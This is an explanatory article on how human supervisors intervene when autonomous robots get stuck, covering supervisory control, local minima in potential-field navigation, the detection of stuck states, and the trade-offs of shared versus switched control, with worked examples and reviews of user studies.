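# How people intervene when an autonomous system gets stuck

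## What does it mean to supervise an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person commanding each step. Many still have a supervisor, or operator, who watches the system and can change what it does. The supervisor matters most when the system gets stuck, meaning it keeps running but makes no progress towards its goal. It may stand still, drive in circles or wait for an answer.

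*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot in four unknown tunnels. In one tunnel, the robot passes an intersection, meets obstacles and stops in a narrow passage near a wall. The supervisor sits elsewhere and has only a screen. A three-dimensional map in the middle grows as the robot moves and shows its planned route. The screen also has the robot's camera pictures, its task list, messages about errors and the connection, and an emergency stop. If the supervisor waits, the robot may free itself or may stay stuck until the mission ends. Participants could help once per tunnel by marking a waypoint on the map, an intermediate place that the robot then reaches by itself.

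### Supervisory control

Engineers use the term supervisory control when a machine does a task and a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. The idea comes from space research in the 1960s. At the time, people operated remote mechanical arms in real time over short distances, often through direct linkages. This doesn't work well on the Moon, because the operator on Earth sees each movement late and the corrections are delayed too. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer-controlled unit at the far end that could make limited decisions while people supervised it from Earth. Such a unit can react immediately to its own sensors, so the delay only limits how quickly the operator can assign tasks and check the results.

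Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied the subject for decades. In his strict definition, people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by sensing, acting, measuring the result and correcting its own movements. In *Automation*, Sheridan split the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. In the tunnel, the supervisor decides which branches to search, enters the tasks, watches the map, works out why the robot has halted, marks a waypoint and remembers the narrow passage for the next mission. Intervening is a small part of this job, and its success depends on the diagnosis. A supervisor who mistakes a steep slope for a dead end will send the robot the wrong way.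 This is why designers care so much about situation awareness, the supervisor's grasp of what the system and its surroundings are doing and will probably do next.

Supervisory control usually takes one of two forms. Either the machine runs continuously and the person checks on it from time to time and steps in when needed, or the machine carries out one instruction, reports the result and waits for the next. The supervisor of a tunnel robot may switch from one form to the other during a mission. *CERBERUS* (2022) describes such a switch in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had robots search underground courses for hidden objects. A software bug kept triggering the command to drive home, even when the robot had orders to continue exploring. After about 38 minutes the supervisor was steering more and more often, and after 54 minutes the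 supervisor turned off autonomous exploration and used only manual waypoints.

A robot that explores continuously can be stuck for a long time before anyone notices. If the robot instead waits for every instruction, the supervisor can easily see when it needs one, but it stands idle whenever the supervisor is busy.

Engineers use scales of levels of automation to rank the many arrangements between driving a robot by hand and leaving it alone. *Telerobotics* (2016), a chapter in a robotics handbook, puts direct control, in which the user moves the robot without automated help, at one extreme and supervisory control at the other. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), has ten steps. At the first step, the person does the whole job. At the fifth, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.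 At the tenth, the computer acts without asking and need not inform anyone. Such scales help designers decide what to automate. Critics object that they assign each function to either the person or the computer and neglect work that the two do together. The scales also suit a finished design better than a rescue, in which one supervisor may stop the robot, correct its map and drive it by hand within a minute.

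### The forms an intervention can take

In the broad sense, an intervention is any human input that changes the system's behaviour during a task. The supervisor of the halted robot has eight main options, listed here in order of how much of the robot's movement they determine.

| Intervention | What the supervisor does | What the robot still does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Presses the emergency stop before the tracks grind into the wall | Nothing until it restarts |
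| Approve or refuse | Accepts or rejects a proposal to back out and try the left branch | Makes the plan and carries it out |
| Answer a question | Replies "passable" or "blocked" to a query about the gap ahead | Chooses the route in the light of the answer |
| Correct a belief | Marks on the map that the "wall" is only dust in the air | Plans again with the corrected map |
| Add a waypoint | Marks a point at the mouth of a side tunnel | Finds its own way there and goes on exploring |
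| Reshape the path | Drags the planned route away from the wall, or closes off the narrow passage | Follows the new route and avoids obstacles |
| Blend inputs | Pushes a joystick to the left while the robot's planner keeps running | Contributes to every movement |
| Take direct control | Drives the robot out with the joystick | Executes the commands |

Direct control stops the system from making any of its own choices. In a partial intervention, the person changes a goal, path, constraint or belief, and the system keeps making choices as it carries out the task. Examples include waypoints, reshaped paths, corrected beliefs and blended inputs.

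A system's "belief" is its stored estimate of its surroundings. Correcting a belief can be valuable even when the robot is moving freely. In the Subterranean Challenge, a team scored a point only if it identified an object correctly and reported its location to within five metres. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, describe a screen where their team's supervisor could correct an object's type or location before submitting it, without changing the robot's route. To move a robot, the supervisor could send a waypoint or drive with a joystick. The team had built its four robots to work without help, and the supervisor intervened only five times in the 60-minute final run.

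A supervisor can also influence a route without drawing it. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested the system of another team in the contest, led by the Australian science agency CSIRO. Its supervisor could mark a region of the map as a priority, even if nobody yet knew its full extent, and the robots continued exploring under the new priorities. The supervisor could also create a task such as "go to this place", and the robots would bid for it so that the best-placed and best-equipped one took it. In *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction* (2025), the operator moves a game controller, and the software predicts from these movements where they want to go and replans the path.

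Blending is the most intimate of the partial interventions, and the usual name for it is shared control: human input and the system's own plan jointly determine each movement. The simplest rule is a weighted average. If *h* is the person's command and *r* the command from the robot's planner, the robot executes

α*h* + (1 − α)*r*,

where α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1 the person has direct control, and with α = 0 the robot drives alone. *SAPS* (2026) tested a fixed α of 0.5 on robots that run on a pretrained model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A fixed average has a weakness that the tunnel robot makes plain. If the planner pushes towards the wall and the person pulls back equally hard, the two commands cancel and the robot stays where it is. One task in *SAPS* did require the person to push steadily against the model's own direction, and blending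 failed to reduce workload in that set of tasks.

The degree of assistance can also vary from moment to moment. The method in *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) helps little while the robot is far from obstacles and likely goals, and more when it is about to collide or reach a goal. However, shared control can make users feel less in control. Some participants in that study complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own and at times did not follow their commands. Control switching, called traded control in older work, avoids this ambiguity because either the person or the system has full control at any moment.

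### Intervenability

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines intervention more narrowly, as an unplanned and exceptional act of human control whose effect is limited to a period of time or a part of the process. Afterwards the automation resumes. A system has intervenability if its interface systematically supports such acts by letting the user see enough of the process to judge it, find out which steps are possible, start one quickly, end it, and undo it.

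His main example is a car that parks itself. The driver sees small children approaching and pauses the manoeuvre until they have passed. On another occasion she notices that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected ground around a tree. She could take over and park the car herself. She could also stand between the car and the tree so that the sensors register an obstacle, or instruct the system to change direction further from the tree. Or she could press a button each time the car should change direction and leave everything else to the system. The last three options affect what the system senses, how it decides and when it acts, respectively.

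Herrmann contrasts intervention with switching a system off. Some truck drivers turn off the automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances, because cars joining the road close in front of the truck trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to turn it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it comes back on. Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which is a lasting change to the system. A driver who presses the button at every entrance has a reason to reconfigure the assistant. Similarly, the supervisor of the robot that kept heading home was repeatedly steering it to compensate for a bug that only a repair could remove.

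This is a sound design goal, but it does not describe all the help people give robots. In the missions with an operator that Robinson and colleagues studied, the robots spent 70 percent of the time on tasks the operator had directed. Help on that scale is routine, so the broader definition of intervention fits the experiments better.

Herrmann also ranks interventions on six levels of mental effort. Pausing the system is the easiest. Taking over comes next, since an experienced driver can rely on habit. Changing a rule or a threshold is harder, because the user has to anticipate the effect. The next three levels are trying out a change to see what happens, arranging one for the future, and intervening in several processes that affect one another. This order differs from a ranking by control, since a small correction may take more thought than taking the wheel. Herrmann derived it from a theory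 of how people plan their actions and did not test it. It is also less convincing for a remote operator, who drives by camera and has fewer habits to rely on than a motorist.

### What user studies measure

Researchers use experiments to determine whether an intervention is easy or effective. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that the most common evaluation tool was the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire about workload, the effort a task demands of a person. Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often combine the answers into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The combined score can hide trade-offs. For example, if an interface lowers mental demand by 30 points but raises frustration by 30, a simple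 average stays the same.

Other common measures are completion time, success rate and tracking error (how far the robot strays from its intended path). Studies of supervision often also measure the share of time the robot is under human control. People rate how easy or useful an interface is in usability questionnaires, and choose or rank options in preference questions. Jiang and colleagues also measured how each intervention affected the robot. They ended the simulation when the participant placed a waypoint, then ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would cover.

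These measures can conflict within a single experiment. Robinson and colleagues ran twelve 30-minute missions on a real outdoor course. In half, the operator could direct the robots; in the rest, the robots explored alone and the operator only confirmed what they had found. With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when they explored alone. When directing the robots, the operators reported higher mental, physical and time demands, and they took longer to look at a new detection, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds compared with 1 minute 8 seconds. Yet they mostly rated the course as harder to complete when they had to watch without helping. The study had only two operators, both experts. Some of the gain in objects may also come from better reports rather than better exploration, because the rules for the autonomous missions barred the operator from correcting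 an object's type or position.

People also sometimes prefer the control method that demands more work. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 participants had two ways to control a robot that herds a swarm of other robots, high-level commands and teleoperation (direct remote control). Participants described teleoperation as a constant demand on their attention, and it also scored higher on workload. Ten of the 24 still preferred it. One explained, "I like to have control over the agent at all times."

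Confidence is an even less reliable guide. Among the 19 people in the tunnel study who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8, and people with intermediate experience 4.2. But Jiang and colleagues found that the robot covered clearly more area after waypoints from experts and intermediates than it did without help, and not significantly more after waypoints from novices.

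Even completion time can be misleading. *SAPS* calculates it over successful trials only, so a method that fails on the hardest attempts can look fast. Samples are also often small. In the review by Hagenow and colleagues, 41 of the 195 papers had fewer than two participants, and the median among studies with more than two was ten. A study with ten participants may be enough to reveal a large difference in speed, but it can easily miss a moderate difference in workload, so a non-significant result does not show that two interfaces are equally demanding.

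## Why do autonomous systems get stuck, and can it be foreseen?

A robot can get stuck even when its sensors, motors and software work as designed. The textbook case comes from the artificial potential field, a steering method that Oussama Khatib introduced in the mid-1980s. According to *GeoPF* (2025), engineers still use potential fields widely because they are simple and run in real time.

### The artificial potential field

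The software treats the goal as something that attracts the robot and every obstacle as something that repels it. It adds up these imaginary forces, moves the robot a short step in the direction of the total, and repeats the calculation from the new position. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Local Minima Prediction using Dynamic Bayesian Filtering for UGV Navigation*, use a standard version. With the signs arranged so that each force points the way it pushes, the formulas are

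attraction = ξ(*G* − *X*)

repulsion from obstacle *i* = η(1/*d*ᵢ − 1/ρ₀)(1/*d*ᵢ²)*n*ᵢ

Here *X* is the robot's position, *G* is the goal, *d*ᵢ is the distance to the obstacle, and *n*ᵢ is an arrow of length one pointing from the obstacle to the robot. The constants ξ and η set the strength of the two forces. The attraction shrinks steadily as the robot nears the goal. The repulsion is zero at distances of ρ₀ or more and rises steeply close to the obstacle.

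Suppose a robot is attracted to a goal at (10,0) with a force equal to its distance from the goal. A wall stands at x = 5 and runs from y = −6 to y = 6. When the robot is within a distance of 2, the wall's nearest point repels it with force 12(1/*d* − 1/2)/*d*², where *d* is the distance to that point. The robot drives in from the left along the line y = 0. At (3.5,0) the goal pulls with a force of 6.5 and the wall pushes back with 0.9, so the robot continues. At (4,0) it is 1 from the wall, and the push is 12(1 − 1/2)/1 = 6. The pull is also 6, so the forces cancel and the robot stops. If it moved on to (4.2,0), the wall would push it back with a force of 14.

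Moving sideways doesn't help either. At (4,1) the wall's push still cancels the forward pull, but the goal also pulls the robot down towards the line with a force of 1. At (4,6), level with the end of the wall, that sideways pull is 6. So any small move from (4,0) produces a force back towards it. This is a local minimum, a place where the system rates every small move as worse although it has not reached the goal.

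The supervisor can free the robot with one waypoint at (6,9), past the end of the wall. That point temporarily replaces the goal and attracts the robot by the same rule, so the robot slides up along the wall, rounds the end and reaches the waypoint. The software then restores the original goal. The straight line from (6,9) to (10,0) passes about 2.1 from the end of the wall, just out of range of the repulsion. A waypoint at (3,5) would not help, because the robot would reach it, turn towards the goal again and slide back to (4,0).

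This trap depends on the wall being wide. If a thin post at (5,0) replaced the wall and repelled by the same formula, the forces would still balance at (4,0). But if the robot were 0.1 to one side of the line, the post's push would point slightly sideways, driving the robot farther from the line with a force of about 0.6 while the goal pulled it back with only 0.1. The balance is therefore unstable, and any small bump or sensor error sends the robot round the post.

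For an obstacle shaped between a post and a wall, whether the robot gets stuck depends on how flat the near face is. In this example, a curved face traps the robot if its radius of curvature is more than 5, which puts the centre of the curve beyond the goal. Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016) showed more generally, in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, that potential fields work when the obstacles are not too flat and the attraction is not too uneven in different directions, or when the goal is not close to an obstacle's edge.

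A robot has more trouble with a concave obstacle. A textbook from Runestone Academy describes a goal just behind a U-shaped wall. The robot drives into the U, where the goal keeps pulling it forwards and the inner walls push it back from both sides. It would have to drive away from the goal to get out, but a controller that reacts only to its current sensor readings, without a map or a memory of where it has been, has no way to determine this.

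### Reshaping the field by hand

Engineers often picture the field as a landscape. The goal lies at the lowest point, the obstacles are hills, and the robot rolls downhill. A local minimum is a hollow on the way. *IN-HAPTICS*, a 2010 paper by Walker, Andersson and colleagues, described a system that lets an operator reshape this landscape while the robot is under way. The operator sees the landscape on a screen and feels its slopes by moving a stylus on a haptic device, a mechanical arm that pushes back against the hand.

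To change the landscape, the operator switches to a modification mode, picks a few points with the stylus and gives each a new height. The software stretches a smooth surface between these points, as if they were joined by springs, and blends the edges into the surrounding terrain. It then sends the new landscape to the robot wirelessly. If the downhill direction has changed sharply, the robot turns on the spot before driving off.

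In Walker and colleagues' demonstration, two obstacles stood close together between a small wheeled robot and its goal. The robot rolled into the hollow in front of them and stopped. The operator reshaped the surface to remove the hollow, and the robot steered around both obstacles to the goal. The intervention was partial because the operator never drove the robot. Walker and colleagues report only this one rescue and no user study. Setting several points and heights looks like more work than marking one waypoint, but they did not compare the two. The rescue began only after the operator noticed that the robot had stopped.

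### Predicting the trap

A University of Michigan project that began in 2024 aims to help unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) on rough terrain before they get stuck. The Automotive Research Center's *Enhancing UGV Navigation with Adaptive Human Intervention* describes the plan. The vehicle should predict a local minimum before reaching it and show the prediction to an operator, who can suggest a waypoint. The team asks how far ahead the vehicle can make this prediction and which views of the scene help people choose a useful waypoint.

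In 2025, Lee and colleagues published a method for predicting when a vehicle will get stuck. A trap can only form when the attraction and the repulsion lie along the same line, so the method starts when they do. The software calculates the point ahead where the two forces would cancel and assigns a low initial probability that the vehicle will get stuck there. It updates this probability at every step, using the share of sensor readings that hit an obstacle and the share of the ground around the suspected trap that the sensor has already covered. If the probability passes 85 percent, the vehicle halts and reports the trap.

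The team simulated two cases, a long wall and a hallway. Without a prediction, the vehicle stopped at the wall on step 108 and in the hallway on step 63. The new method halted it earlier in both cases, on step 100 (89 percent confidence) and step 54 (90 percent confidence). Two older prediction methods gave no warning in either case.

A warning eight or nine steps ahead is a modest gain. The simulated vehicle halts when it raises the alarm, so it would still stand idle while the supervisor works out what to do, unless a later version keeps driving while it waits for help. The method's confidence also rises as the sensor covers more of the area, so the most confident warnings tend to come late. The test for parallel forces works better when the robot approaches head-on. In the worked example, a robot starting at (0,3) meets the wall at an angle and slides along it, and the forces line up only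 as it arrives at (4,0).

False alarms are unavoidable because a predicted trap can disappear if the sensor picks up another obstacle whose push turns the total force aside. The vehicle would then have driven past without help. Lee and colleagues explain this, but both of their test cases contained a real trap, so the results don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The tests also used a simplified vehicle and no human participants.

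The project has since moved from predicting whether a system will get stuck to helping it escape. The programme in the Automotive Research Center's *2025 ARC Annual Review* (2025) includes a talk called *Human-Autonomy Collaboration for Escaping Local Minima*, and the center's *Publications* has listed a paper with the same title since November 2025.

### Other ways of getting stuck

Supervisors deal with a wider range of problems than local minima, which are easy to define. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) describes walking robots that surveyed woodland while a safety operator stood ready to help. The operators mainly stepped in when the local planner, which chooses the next stretch of movement, found no path, or when the mission planner kept trying new routes without significant progress. A planner can report that it found no path, but a lack of progress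 is harder to detect because someone has to decide what counts as progress and over what period.

Distance along a planned route is a better measure of progress than straight-line distance to the goal, though it depends on the accuracy of the map. Checking whether the straight-line distance is shrinking would detect the robot stuck at the wall, but it would also raise a false alarm during the rescue, when the robot's distance from the goal grows from 6 to almost 10 on the way to the waypoint.

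A robot is at a **dead end** when the way ahead is physically closed and it has to go back. The signs are that every opening in the sensor's view is too narrow, or that the map shows no exit except the entrance. Dust, hanging branches and people who will move in a moment cause false alarms, and the robot's own safety margin can too. The method in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020) enlarges every obstacle by the robot's radius plus a safety distance. The vehicle was long and rectangular, and a circle around it had a radius of about 530 millimetres, which made it clumsy in narrow corridors. The team got much better results after reducing the radius to 400 millimetres, even with an extra 10 percent added back for safety. A gap that the planner treats as closed may therefore be wide enough for the vehicle.

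A robot can get stuck exploring the same area, driving smoothly for a long time but learning nothing new. This can be detected from the robot's history, because it keeps crossing ground it has already covered while the map stops growing. Eto, Taguchi and Yamakawa used route history this way to push vehicles at disaster sites towards exploring when local planning had brought them to a standstill. But a robot also crosses old ground when it backtracks to reach an untried branch or heads home with a low battery, so a detector must take the purpose of the trip into account. Errors in the robot's estimated position can also cause false detections if the software records a new corridor as one already visited.

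An oscillating robot swings from side to side or shuttles back and forth. Potential fields often cause this in narrow passages, where the push from one wall sends the robot towards the other. A detector can compare how far the robot has driven with how far it is from where it started. A robot that drives five metres and ends up 20 centimetres from its starting point is probably oscillating. Yet careful manoeuvring produces a similar pattern. In the experiments in *A Delay-Tolerant Potential-Field-Based Network Implementation of an Integrated Navigation System* (2016), a vehicle that started out facing the wrong way reversed, turned in a tight space and drove to its target. A monitor with a short time window could have wrongly reported a fault.

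**Waiting for confirmation.** Some systems stop because their rules require a person's approval, as driverless cars do in certain situations. This is the easiest case to detect, since the system has sent a request and can time how long it goes unanswered. But the obstacle may move away before anyone replies, in which case the alarm wastes the supervisor's time. Or the network may lose the supervisor's reply, and the supervisor may believe that the system is moving again.

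A software agent can get stuck clicking the same dead button or running the same broken command again and again. A simple detector flags identical actions followed by an identical error or an unchanged screen. It will raise false alarms when repetition is sensible, for example when the agent checks every minute whether a download has finished. It will also miss an agent that rephrases its command each time and gets the same result. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause, which matters because an agent that has missed a message needs different help from one with a bad plan. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) sorts the failures of language-model agents that work with people into communication, situational awareness, planning, awareness of the environment, and personalisation.

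Konrad's *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape* examines the claim that long-running agents get stuck quickly and that an occasional short message from a person is enough to free them. The log of his own session had 192 entries marked as coming from the user, but he had typed only 40 of them. The other 152 were reports from worker sessions, so counting every entry would have overstated the human help almost fivefold. Even with a correct count, one person's log is weak evidence for the claim because it cannot show how the agents would have done without the messages.

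In all these cases, a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare the trouble is. Suppose a robot drives 1,000 stretches of ground and would get stuck on 20 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the traps and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the other stretches would produce 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so almost three out of four calls for help would be unnecessary. This is a realistic worry because the forest robots rarely needed help, and each intervention was short.

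### Why not engineer the traps away?

An obvious objection to asking people for help with local minima is that engineers who can calculate where a robot will get stuck should change the software to prevent it.

In the worked example, a global planner, which searches a map of the whole area, would find the route of roughly 14 units around the end of the wall. Konolige's *A Gradient Method for Realtime Robot Control* described a field in which the downhill direction follows the optimal path to the goal from any point. Such a field sends the robot at (4,0) towards the end of the wall because it accounts for the wall's full length. Another option is to calculate the field with Laplace's equation, which physicists use for electric voltage. Its solutions never contain local minima, as Pritamani (2026) explains in *Frontier Voltage Boost Laplacian Path Planning*. But the software has to solve the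 equation for every point in the space, whereas the ordinary potential field needs a calculation only at the points of interest.

Software can also repair the ordinary field. *The Bulldozer Technique* (Baziyad, Al Shohna and Rabie, 2025) fills in the hollows automatically, much as the operator did by hand in 2010. *DRPA-MPPI* (Fuke, Endo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a planner that simulates many short future paths and favours those that score best. If the simulated paths show that the robot is heading into a trap, the software adds a force that pushes it away.

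Lee and colleagues defend the potential field because it needs little computing power, works most of the time and is easy for remote supervisors to understand. That may justify keeping it, but it doesn't show that a person is the best remedy when it fails. They compared their method with other ways of predicting a trap, not with a planner that would have driven around it. Pappas and colleagues make the more practical argument that navigation methods need ever more elaborate software and computing power to solve problems an experienced operator could easily deal with. This is convincing if an operator is already watching the robot, but much less so if one person has to look after twenty.

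The objection is weak when the robot lacks information. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Artificial Potential Fields*, a 2023 review, calls local minima inevitable because the robot has only local information, and says that only a robot with information about the whole environment can detect them. The second claim is too strong, because Lee and colleagues predicted two traps from local readings, but a robot does need a fuller view to be certain. If the robot at (4,0) has a sensor with a range of 2, the sensor covers about 3.5 units of a wall that is 12 units long. No planner can work out from those readings which end is nearer. The robot could pick a side and follow the wall, and in many places that would be enough. On a long barrier, though, this might waste an hour, which a supervisor with a recent aerial photograph could save by setting one waypoint. Disaster sites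 are the standard example. Eto and colleagues point out that they change quickly, which makes earlier maps unreliable.

Sometimes a system gets stuck because it doesn't have enough computing time. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues studied scheduling, routing and layout problems, which have too many possible solutions for a computer to check them all (*Human-Guided Simple Search*, 2000). They had the computer find local minima and the person escape them. Faster computers have changed when such help is worthwhile, but they haven't removed the underlying difficulty.

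Better planning also cannot help when every route to the goal is blocked. In another of the experiments from 2016, the researchers placed a barrier across the whole workspace, between the vehicle and its goal. The vehicle navigated by a harmonic field, the kind that Laplace's equation produces. The field around it became completely flat, so the vehicle stayed where it was. That was the correct response to an impossible task, but it would have looked just like a fault to a supervisor watching the screen. Someone still had to remove the barrier or choose another goal. Similarly, a robot that stops at a door it has no permission to open will wait there, even with a perfect map and a complete plan, until a person with the authority to decide gives an answer.

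## Should the supervisor take the controls or only steer the system's choices?

The robot that stopped in front of the wide wall has to get around one end of it. A supervisor could drive it there with a joystick, or mark one waypoint and leave the driving to the robot. With the joystick, the supervisor decides exactly how close the robot comes to the wall and always knows which way it will turn next, but can't look away until the robot is past the wall. Marking a waypoint takes only a few seconds of attention, but the supervisor has to accept whatever route the software picks, and the robot may work against the correction or misinterpret it.

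In experiments that offered the choice, about half of people did not choose the partial intervention even when it would have saved them time or effort.

### Policy blending

Roboticists call the weighted average of the person's and the robot's commands policy blending, where a policy is the rule that determines a system's next movement. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, write the robot's action as

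*u* = (1 − α) · human + α · robot.

Here α is the robot's share of the control, whereas in the earlier formula it was the person's. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes control switching as the special case in which α is always 0 or 1.

Blending can be dangerous because two safe commands can average into a collision. Suppose a robot's centre is 2 metres from the centre of a post straight ahead and must stay at least 0.8 metres from it. The person steers 30 degrees left and the planner 30 degrees right. Either course would pass the post at a distance of 1 metre. With α = 0.5, the average is straight ahead and the robot hits the post. With α = 0.2, the robot heads 18 degrees left, which would bring it within about 0.6 metres, so it still hits. It gets past only if the person or the planner has at least about 90 percent of the control.

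Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traced the problem to the order of the calculation. The planner chooses a single best path before the averaging, without accounting for where the person is trying to go. A path around the left of the post may be almost as good, but the planner has already discarded it.

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a search program to find situations in which shared control fails. Blending the person's commands with the robot's caused collisions even when the simulated person steered almost perfectly, because the two were heading for opposite sides of an obstacle. The researchers then reproduced some of the failures on a real robot arm with a joystick.

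One remedy is to check the average before the robot carries it out. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures the distance from a robot arm to the nearest obstacle, subtracts a safety margin and limits how much of the remaining distance the arm may use up in one step. This limit shrinks to zero at the margin. A strong pull towards the goal can outweigh a repulsive force but not this limit, although the software that solves the equations satisfies it only approximately. In a virtual-reality study, ten participants reported more trust and less interference when using this method, and on the whole they preferred it.

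However, such a guard may replace a collision with a standstill. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) describes a car trying to merge into heavy traffic under blended control. The planner finds no route that is safe enough, so it plans to stay put, and the guard overrides every attempt by the driver to pull out. Control switching would let the driver go, but the car would also obey mistaken commands immediately. For example, a driver who has been reading a book may look up, wrongly decide that the car is about to crash and jerk the wheel. Both cases are illustrations, not experiments, but the first shows that shared control can itself cause a system to get stuck.

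Other methods treat the person's input as evidence about the goal instead of averaging a joystick command with a path. The robot estimates which object the person wants and helps move the arm there. The version that Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested avoided collisions, but it sometimes got stuck at the wrong object. In one case, two bottles stood one behind the other, and the simulated person steered almost straight for the far one, but the arm stopped at the near one. The software gave much more weight to a goal once the arm was close to it, so it overestimated the probability that the near bottle was the target. The simulated person was pushing only gently by then, and the robot's own command cancelled the push. A full push on the joystick freed the arm, so a real user would eventually reach the far bottle, but would have to "fight" the robot first.

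### Strong or timid help

Blending can go wrong in these ways, so the designer has to decide how large the robot's share of control should be. Dragan and Srinivasa compared two modes on HERB, a two-armed household robot. Eight students moved their own arms in front of a sensor, and HERB's arm followed to grasp an object on a table. The closer the person's arm position came to the predicted target, the higher the confidence the software calculated. In the timid mode, the robot's share grew with confidence but levelled off short of full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

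The researchers also varied how hard the object was to reach and whether the robot was helping with the right object. There were always two objects, and the student had to grasp the farther one. In the "right" condition, the researchers gave the robot the correct target. In the "wrong" condition, the robot treated whichever object was closest as the target and headed for it until the student's movements made the real target clear.

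Preferences depended on how hard the task was and whether the robot was right. When the task was hard and the robot was right, all eight students preferred aggressive help. When the robot was wrong, they clearly preferred timid help. When the task was easy and the robot was right, they split evenly. Some of those who chose timid help did so because they felt more in control, even though it was slightly slower.

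Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer on average, but the robot in this experiment was wrong half the time. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, calculated from the same data that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16 percent of the time. By that estimate, a wrong takeover added about five times as much time as a correct one saved. The threshold is rough, because only eight people took part and each did every combination once, and it would change with the robot, the task and how easily a person can correct a mistake. But the asymmetry is plausible, since a person has to notice the mistake and then overcome it.

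The result also helps explain a disagreement between earlier studies. Users in one study liked aggressive assistance best, while users in another preferred manual control even though it took more mental effort. Dragan and colleagues concluded that neither mode is better in general. The robot should help less when it is unsure of the person's goal, more when the task is hard, and as much as each user likes when the task is easy.

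### HI-DWA

A robot can also take a person's command into account without averaging it with its own. *HI-DWA* (Kalliokoski, Sakcak and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for telepresence robots, wheeled machines with a camera that let a distant person attend a meeting or tour a building. The method, called the Human-Influenced Dynamic Window Approach, adds the person's commands to the dynamic window approach, a common way of steering a robot along a planned path.

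Several times a second, the software samples combinations of forward and turning speed that the robot can reach almost immediately within its acceleration limits. It simulates where each combination would take the robot over a short period and discards any that would hit a known obstacle. It then scores the rest by how well they follow the planned path, approach the goal and keep away from obstacles. If the person is moving the joystick, the software also applies a penalty that grows with the difference between each combination and the person's command. It chooses the combination with the best score.

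Suppose the robot's three candidates are to turn left at half a radian (almost 30 degrees) per second, go straight, or turn right at the same rate, all with the same forward speed. The person asks for the left turn, and the penalty is 100 for each radian per second of difference between a candidate's turn rate and the requested one.

| Candidate | Navigation cost | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
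| Left | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Straight | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Right | 20 | 100 | 120 |

Without any input, the robot would go straight, with a penalty of 10. With the input, it turns left because that option has the lowest total penalty, 30. If there is a box on the left, the software discards the left turn before adding up any penalties, and the robot goes straight however hard the person pushes.

If a post stands straight ahead instead and the other costs are unchanged, the robot alone would turn right, at a cost of 20. If the person asks for left, an equal blend of the two turns would send the robot into the post. But the software has discarded "straight", so the robot turns left at a cost of 30. The method avoids the weakness of averaging because it only picks movements that it has checked as a whole. It can't protect the robot from an obstacle that the sensors miss, and if all three candidates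 collided, no joystick command could get the robot moving.

The size of the penalty determines how much influence the person has. If it were 30 instead of 100 in the first case, the total for going straight would be 25, lower than for the left turn, so the robot would go straight despite the person's input. Kalliokoski and colleagues set the penalty by asking eight people to try four combinations of settings. Six preferred a combination with the higher penalty, in which the robot also continued straight ahead for two seconds after the person let go. This prevented it from swinging back abruptly to its planned path.

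### Faster and easier, but no more popular

Kalliokoski and colleagues then compared this method with control switching. Thirty-two people wore virtual-reality headsets and rode along with a simulated robot that was late for a meeting. A green line on the floor showed its route. The robot's sensors could not detect the potholes, traffic cones and scaffolding in the way, so participants had to correct the route. With control switching, they pressed a button to take over and drove with a joystick. With shared control, the same joystick only nudged the robot to one side while it continued towards the meeting room.

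Shared control took about 8 percent less time than control switching, averaging 172.37 seconds compared with 187.17 seconds. Participants had three collisions with control switching and none with shared control. Of the 32 participants, 22 said shared control was easier, but they split evenly on which method they preferred.

The time difference is statistically clear, but the researchers hadn't registered it as a hypothesis in advance. The design of the controls may explain some of it. Under shared control, the joystick could change the robot's direction but not slow it down. Under control switching, the robot stopped when the participant pressed the button and stood still until the joystick moved, so participants who paused to think lost time only with this method.

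The evidence on workload is weaker. Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only effort differed significantly, with a median of 15 for shared control and 25 for switching, and that difference barely reached significance in a one-sided test. If there were no real differences and the six scales were independent, at least one would still reach significance about one time in four.

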